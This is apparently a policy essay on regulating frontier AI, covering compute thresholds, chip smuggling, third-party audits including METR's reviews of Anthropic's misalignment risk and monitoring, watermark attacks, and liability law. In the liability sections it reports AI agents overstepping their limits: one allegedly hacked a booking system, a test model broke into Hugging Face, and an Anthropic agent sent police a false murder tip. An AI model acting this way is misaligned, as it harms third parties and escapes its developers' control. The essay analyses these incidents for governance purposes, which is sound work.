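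The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra duties on the provider of such a model. Biden's order used 10^26, and so does SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

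| Training run | Estimated compute | Against 10^25 (EU AI Act) | Against 10^26 (2023 order, SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 63% | 6.3% |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 times the threshold | 36% |

The larger model therefore passes the European threshold but not the Californian one. With the same data, a model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Training the larger model would also be hard to hide, because it would take about 104 days on ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice).

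### Whether a threshold picks out the right models

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds on fairly narrow grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, an outsider can check the figure, and the calculation costs very little. Heim and Koessler wanted governments to use compute only as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, and to base developers' obligations on what that examination found.

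Sara Hooker, who then led Cohere's research lab, doubted that compute thresholds would work even as a filter. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023. Within a year, a Llama 3 model with only 8 billion parameters outperformed it. By the formula above, the Llama model took about a fifth as much compute to train.

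Much of what has happened since supports her. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that roughly matched OpenAI's best public model, o1.

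DeepSeek also showed that developers can cheaply give a small model a large one's abilities through distillation, or training one model on another's output. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, scored 47%. The small model's developer doesn't need the large model's training budget and may not need its owner's consent. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its Claude models.

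The EU and California both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the initial training towards their compute thresholds, so a developer cannot avoid a threshold by shifting compute to those stages. Neither counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this undermines thresholds, because a model can become more capable without further training by using more compute to answer each question. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model.

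Hooker is right that a threshold will miss some dangerous models, so regulators shouldn't treat every model below it as safe. But that is a weak reason to abolish the threshold, since regulators would then have to examine every model or pick them by hand. The EU's version is better than California's because the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, and a developer above the threshold can contest its model's classification. A fixed number will also catch more and more models as chips get cheaper. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. They found that a threshold tied to the largest training run so far would catch a much steadier number each year.

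### Following the chips

All of this assumes that developers report their training runs honestly. FLI's idea for catching those who don't came from Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which appeared shortly before the pause letter, proposes that firmware on each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, the parameter values held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to prove to inspectors that it produced those snapshots. Governments would also monitor the supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of chips the inspectors didn't know about. Consumer devices would be exempt, and the developer's data and model would stay confidential.

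FLI's brief slightly overstated Shavit's proposal. It describes firmware that alerts regulators, whereas Shavit's firmware would keep evidence for an inspector to collect later. He also presented the design as a set of technical problems that researchers still had to solve.

Still, inspectors could detect a forbidden run by checking relatively few chips. If 1% of the chips in a country took part in the run, an inspector who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that did, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The inspector would need a complete list of chips to choose from, which Yudkowsky's plan to track every GPU sold would provide.

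The case of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, suggests that no such list exists. American officials suspect the company of helping move Nvidia's most powerful chips to China in breach of export controls. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In June federal agents inspected Megaspeed in person, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. No charges were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

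The inspection and the ban did not stop the flow of chips. In November 2025, Megaspeed brought at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia, according to Malaysian trade records. Stanciuc (2026) relays this Bloomberg finding in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. If each chip did 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible figure for that generation, these chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 66 days.

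Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told American officials its partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had. Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything in place. In December it said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but it did not say how many chips were there. It told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, and two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia maintains that its ban on sales and shipments is still in force and that the Commerce Department has since let it send only parts and replacements.

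Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He also said the company had complied with export controls.

As far as the public record shows, Washington relied on the seller's counts and occasional visits, which is much less than Shavit proposed, so the case doesn't show that chips are impossible to trace. It is good evidence against letting a company that profits from every sale keep the register. The case matters less for the handful of well-known frontier laboratories, because a government doesn't need to trace smuggled chips to learn that OpenAI or Google is training a model.

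### What an audit needs

FLI wanted accredited third-party auditors to test and certify general-purpose models, along with any system likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing, before release. To be certified, a developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks and disclosed any that remained. FLI complained in the brief that the voluntary American framework of the time let organisations "accept" risks they were creating for everyone else.

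*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how auditing might work for frontier models. Its dozens of co-authors include Bengio, as well as staff at several auditing organisations, who would gain if audits became compulsory.

An auditor first needs access, which Brundage and colleagues take to include model internals, the training process, records of how the company makes decisions, and interviews with staff. Most outside assessments instead rely on public information and publicly available products. When developers grant more access, they usually do so through private contracts and can influence the assessment's timing and scope and what the assessor publishes.

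The auditor then has to choose tests, which can easily be too narrow. A model can do damage inside the company before any customer uses it, and good test results don't show whether someone could steal its weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organisation. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems, so auditors should specify the conditions under which each finding expires.

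Test results also need a standard to be judged against. FLI wrote of residual risks "deemed tolerable" but did not explain who would decide this. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors judge a company against regulations, industry best practice and its own safety policy. Using the company's own policy is a weakness if the other two standards are lax, because a company can easily comply with a policy that promises little.

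An auditor chosen and paid by the developer may soften its findings, because a harsh report could lose the auditor its next contract. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and a body to supervise auditors. They also want each audit to state how much confidence it deserves on a four-level scale. The first level matches the best current practice. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not feasible yet.

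Finally, somebody has to act on the finding. Here the best evidence comes from hiring software.

### The New York experiment

New York City's Local Law 144, the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, took effect in July 2023. It covers automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. An employer must have the tool independently audited every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains.

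The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each group and divides each rate by the highest one. If a tool selects 40% of men and 28% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Auditors commonly treat anything below 0.8 as a warning sign. This is far simpler than testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities, yet *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law still lets the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may even leave out some historical data if they disclose the omission.

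For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, under 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. For a transparency law, this uncertainty is arguably worse than a high rate of known violations.

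DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, later examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has promised to enforce the law more actively.

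Audits of frontier models should avoid some of these problems, because a compute threshold is much harder to dispute than a definition of hiring software and there are only a few laboratories to watch. But the Comptroller found that the city missed most of the potential violations at companies it had already chosen to review, which is discouraging for enforcement.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

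The most detailed outside examinations of a frontier developer so far come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where models pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. That reason gets weaker with each new model. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

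METR could not rule out that the models were misaligned. It called the report "far from adequate" for doing so with confidence, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. METR also saw examples, withheld from the public, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check the company's reasoning but not gather their own evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

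METR's access then improved. From 15 October, six of its staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic gave up its veto, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November and covers the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

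The deeper access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. That danger is real, but withholding the details is also convenient for Anthropic. METR could publish its overall conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Without that evidence, readers outside the company have to trust METR. Financial audits also require this trust, but unlike METR, financial auditors answer to a regulator.

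### Who has to be audited now

The EU comes closest to requiring external evaluation. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, commits signatories to use independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk. Developers are exempt if their model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and could not find any. Brundage and colleagues think the supply of auditors has to grow rapidly, so companies may well rely on the second exemption. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not.

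In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the White House accord, a set of commitments that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed with President Trump in September 2026. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also promised to set minimum internal standards for controlling their models by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

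The pledges are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on the last day of the year. The accord is still a step forward, because it makes outside auditing a normal expectation for companies that had no general duty to accept it. But it falls well short of the mandatory, independent audits that FLI and its allies asked the Senate for that same month in a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation. They also warned in the letter that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as the companies allow.

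The three proposals in Congress would all write testing into law, but they differ on who would do it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under the SAFE AI Act, the government's embedded evaluators would test models before release and before the company uses them internally. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. Government testers don't depend on the company for their next contract, and could see secrets that a private firm would struggle to get. Private verifiers can probably hire faster and pay more. If Congress chooses them, it will need to decide who selects and pays them, because a verifier that the developer can dismiss would have the same reason to be lenient as an auditor hired under the accord.

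## Watermarks, provenance and liability for harm

Auditors and regulators do most of their work before a developer releases a model. After the release, people need a way to tell which pictures and texts a model produced, and somebody has to pay for the harm it does.

The letter proposed watermarking for two purposes, which need different marks. A mark that distinguishes synthetic content from real has to be in a model's output, where the public can check for it. Tracing a leaked model requires a mark in the model itself, preferably a secret one. Output marks had wider support, including from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper and otherwise disliked the letter.

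### Signed records of origin

The main provenance standard comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. A camera or image generator that follows the standard attaches a record of origin to each file, for example that an AI model made the picture. It also computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture, and signs the record and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can then check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

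A signature shows who vouched for a picture but doesn't prove that the picture is authentic. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera had not taken.

The more common problem is that the record gets lost. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many platforms discard it when they process an upload. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a fake video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers it was fake, in a notice in the video's description. That month the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-made items on several large platforms and found correct labels on about 30%. Some of the companies involved belong to C2PA, so the obstacle is probably not technical. As long as platforms discard records, a missing record is not evidence that a picture is real.

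### The green list

Copied text carries no metadata, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues gave the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, the software uses the previous one to split the vocabulary pseudorandomly into a "green list" and a "red list", and it makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. The test is:

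z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the number expected by chance.

In a 200-token passage with γ = 0.25, someone writing without the watermark would use about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the passage has 90 green tokens, z is 6.5, well above a typical detection threshold of 4. If a paraphrase leaves only 62, z falls to about 2 and the watermark goes undetected.

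Lowering the threshold to 2 would make false accusations far more common. About one in 30,000 unwatermarked texts passes a threshold of 4, but about one in 44 passes a threshold of 2. A university that checked 100,000 honest essays would wrongly flag about 2,300 instead of three.

Longer texts are easier to detect. If paraphrasing leaves the same 31% of tokens green, z reaches 4 at about 830 tokens. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), a follow-up study by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, found a similar threshold of about 800 tokens on average after heavy human paraphrasing. So the method could catch a lightly edited essay but would struggle with a social media post.

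A determined attacker can do better than paraphrasing. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues showed in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) that an attacker could spend under $50 querying a model and learn enough about its watermark to remove it more than 80% of the time. The attacker could also forge the watermark, making a person's writing look machine-generated. Image watermarks can also be removed. The winners of a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024 stripped 95.7% of the marks with little damage to the pictures. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner published UnMarker, an attack that needs no knowledge of the watermarking scheme. It cut detection to 43% or less, even for marks built into the structure of an image.

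Most people will never try to evade watermarks, so watermarks can still label much ordinary AI content. They are weakest against propagandists and fraudsters, who were the main reason for wanting them.

### Marks inside a model

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) based its recommendation about leaks on one case. In early March 2023, someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model online, and Meta could not work out who. FLI wanted governments to require watermarks in models so that developers could take legal action against leakers.

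One way to watermark a model is to adjust some of its parameters during training so that a secret calculation on them produces an identifying code. Another is to train the model to give odd answers to secret inputs, which lets the owner test a suspect model without seeing its parameters. Suppose the owner of an image classifier trains it to mislabel 100 secret pictures. A copy would give nearly all of the same wrong labels, while an unrelated model that works properly would give almost none of them. To also identify the leaker, the developer has to give each recipient a differently marked copy.

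FLI overstated the case when it called this "effective protection" against theft. A mark can help prove theft afterwards, but it does not recover the model, and the threat of a lawsuit will not deter a foreign intelligence service. Further training can also weaken the mark. And there is no leak to trace when a developer lets almost anyone download its weights, as Meta did with its next model, Llama 2, four months after the leak. Neither the EU nor California has adopted this recommendation.

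Output watermarks may turn out to be more useful for detecting when one model has been trained on another's output. Tom Sander and colleagues found in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that training on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in a model, even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. A laboratory such as Anthropic, which accuses rivals of training on Claude's answers, could use such a trace as evidence.

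Users of open models can also avoid output watermarks. The software normally adds the mark while the model is generating, so a user who runs the model at home can skip that step. In the original Stable Diffusion image generator, this required deleting one line of code. Developers can try to build the mark into the weights instead, but Thibaud Gloaguen and colleagues tested such methods on language models in 2025 and found that none reliably survived ordinary changes such as fine-tuning.

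### The labelling laws

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. People must disclose any deepfakes they publish, and also any AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it. Companies must also ensure that chatbot users are told they are talking to a machine, as FLI had asked. These duties began on 2 August 2026, though companies with generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act's exemption for open-source software does not cover Article 50, so developers of open image generators must mark their output too, but the law can't stop users who have the code from removing the mark.

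*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises California's AI Transparency Act as requiring developers to build in watermarking and provenance. The Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their developers must put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. The Act does not cover text, which is sensible because paraphrasing easily removes a watermark.

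The next stage addresses the scheme's weakest parts. From 1 January 2027, large platforms in California must show users the provenance data in a file and may not knowingly strip it. Websites that host models for download may not knowingly offer a generator that lacks the required disclosures. The platform rule looks more promising than the hosting rule, because a few large companies control what most people see, while anyone can modify a downloaded model.

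Election advertising shows how little can be expected of voluntary disclosure. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70% did not disclose it. Not all of these videos were deceptive, since some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage. More than half of the states ban deceptive AI campaign media or require disclaimers on it, but Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts have blocked the laws in Hawaii and California because they might suppress parody and satire. A duty to mark files is probably easier to defend in court than a ban on deceptive speech, because officials do not have to decide what is misleading.

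### Negligence and strict liability

Most American liability for accidents rests on negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. FLI wanted strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems likely to serve critical functions, so that the victim would not have to prove carelessness.

FLI also wanted developers to share liability with deployers, the companies that put a model to use, whenever the developer had authorised the deployment. Under "joint and several" liability, a victim can collect the full amount from either company, and the two companies then settle their shares between themselves. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system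 and displaced another customer. The model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised the agent and the user might all bear some blame, and it would be unreasonable to expect the displaced customer to work out each one's share.

FLI's reasoning did not quite support its demand for strict liability. It wrote that the law should put a cost on "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence. Strict liability also makes diligent developers pay for harm, so it needs a further argument.

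Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke, makes the case for strict liability in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*. American courts already apply strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains however careful everyone is. Porcaro argues that advanced AI poses such a risk to digital infrastructure. Strict liability would also spare judges and juries from working out what reasonable care means in a field where the research changes every few months. This reasoning has a precedent in mass production. An article in Lawfare quotes Justice Roger Traynor's observation that manufacturing processes are often valuable secrets, which the public cannot inspect or understand. Courts responded by making manufacturers liable for defective products even when they had taken reasonable care.

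Another reason for strict liability is that a negligence rule gives a developer little reason to withhold a model that is dangerous despite every reasonable precaution, since the developer would owe nothing for the harm it caused. Under strict liability, the developer has to weigh the remaining danger against the profit.

Porcaro's main example is less persuasive. In July 2026 OpenAI tested a model with few safeguards, and the model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. A court might well find ordinary carelessness on those facts. Porcaro also concedes that courts have usually limited strict liability to physical injury and property damage, so stolen data might not qualify.

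FLI has since narrowed its demand. In the FLI paper *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) asks for strict liability only when the most powerful systems cause catastrophic harm. This is easier to defend than the 2023 version, which would have covered every harm from a general-purpose model, including bad tax advice. But the new demand limits strict liability to catastrophes, the cases where liability works worst.

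### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would spend several hundred million dollars to remove the risk. But a firm worth $10 billion can't lose more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Strict liability does not help, because the firm would be bankrupt under either strict liability or negligence.

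The largest developers are worth far more than the firm in this example. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. But a valuation is not cash, and it would presumably collapse after a disaster, when victims would be seeking compensation.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts award punitive damages, a payment on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If the same flaw also had a 10% chance of causing a minor accident that reached court, the court would have to add $9 billion to the award to make up the missing $0.9 billion of expected cost. The $10 billion firm could just about pay that. If the chance were 5%, the court would have to add $18 billion, which would bankrupt the firm again. The proposal fails completely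 when no smaller accident comes before the disaster.

It also faces a legal obstacle. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. If the minor accident did $10 million in damage, punitive damages of $9 billion would be 900 times the compensation. To allow that, courts would have to count potential harm as well as actual harm.

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer covering the full $100 billion would charge at least $1 billion, so the developer would pay for the danger in advance, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect its safety work. But such an insurer would be hard to find. Tsalidis himself writes that a failure could be too large for any insurer to absorb, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Compulsory insurance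 might therefore work more like a ban on the riskiest models. FLI might accept that result, but it should defend it openly.

### The lawsuits so far

The bankruptcy problem has arisen in practice, at a far smaller scale, with Character.ai, which runs chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Other families also sued. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, early in 2026 and filed for bankruptcy in October.

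Character.ai was once valued at $1 billion, but it listed assets of only $50 million to $100 million in its bankruptcy filing. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. The chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, so the lawsuits were only part of the cause. Families who have not settled may have to share what is left with other creditors. Garcia had also sued Google, which had hired back the company's founders, and Google joined the settlement. FLI's shared liability was meant to give claimants a second, richer defendant of this kind.

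The best-known case against OpenAI comes from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. They sued that August, alleging negligence and a defective product. OpenAI denied responsibility in November and argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month.

These lawsuits have had some effect. Character.ai added links to mental health resources and stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. But the Garcia case ended in a settlement, which sets no precedent, so it left open whether a developer is at fault when its chatbot encourages a suicide.

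### Causation and open models

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the victim still has to prove that the AI caused the harm, which can be very hard. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write malware, the developer will reply that the criminal could have found the same code elsewhere. Sometimes nobody knows that an AI was involved. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill out American visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, according to Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. Anthropic told the governments concerned months after the incidents, and it seems to have discovered them only shortly before that. A victim of such an incident would not have known whom to sue.

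The European Commission tried to fix this in 2022 with its proposed AI Liability Directive. Liability would still have depended on fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, which includes renewed calls for legislation.

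The EU's revised Product Liability Directive survived, and it covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even without proof of carelessness. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if the case is too technically complex for the victim to prove, can presume a defect or a causal link that seems likely. Recognised psychological injury counts as harm, so a case like Garcia's could qualify. But only individuals can claim, and the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a company in Hugging Face's position would get nothing. The directive is also narrower than FLI's rule because the victim must prove a defect or persuade the court to presume one.

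Critics also fear that strict liability would hurt innovation. A free model might produce $100 million of benefits for people who never pay its developer, earn the developer $10 million, and do $20 million of harm. Society would be better off with the model, but a strictly liable developer would lose money and withdraw it. Companies that charge for their models can pass some of the cost of liability on to customers, but a developer that gives its weights away can't, nor can it monitor what people do with them. Kahn lists the loss of open-source AI among the possible downsides of strict liability. He adds that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses, presumably to control the uses they would be liable for.

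Exempting open models would be worse, though, since a developer could then avoid liability for its riskiest model by publishing it. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares such an exemption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that shielded charities from lawsuits. Even a gift that does the public a lot of good doesn't excuse the giver from taking care. This is a strong argument for holding open developers liable for negligence, but a weaker one for making them pay for every misuse of a model they released carefully.

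Some people who worry about catastrophe also argue for negligence. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, urges researchers to turn good safety ideas into legal duties instead. A court could then ask whether the developer had carried them out, and an independent audit would be useful evidence of care. The Senate negotiators' September draft leans this way, since it includes a duty of care for AI companies, as Stan reported.

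### Liability in Congress

The hacks of 2026 led other legislators to seek tougher rules. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Trahan drafted the CLAIM Act in October to make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties want criminal as well as civil liability for the makers and users of advanced models.

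The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. When they released an outline in November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promoted its civil penalties and emergency powers but did not mention liability. The discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a regime that Hashim and colleagues call ambitious.

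That wording fits the Hugging Face break-in closely. Nobody at OpenAI told the model to attack the company, and Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI in which it could have negotiated protection. The Australian who lost a place in the fitness class would probably qualify too. But the rule would not obviously help Garcia, whose son used the product, or the victims of a criminal who got a model to do what he intended. FLI's 2023 rule would have covered all of them.
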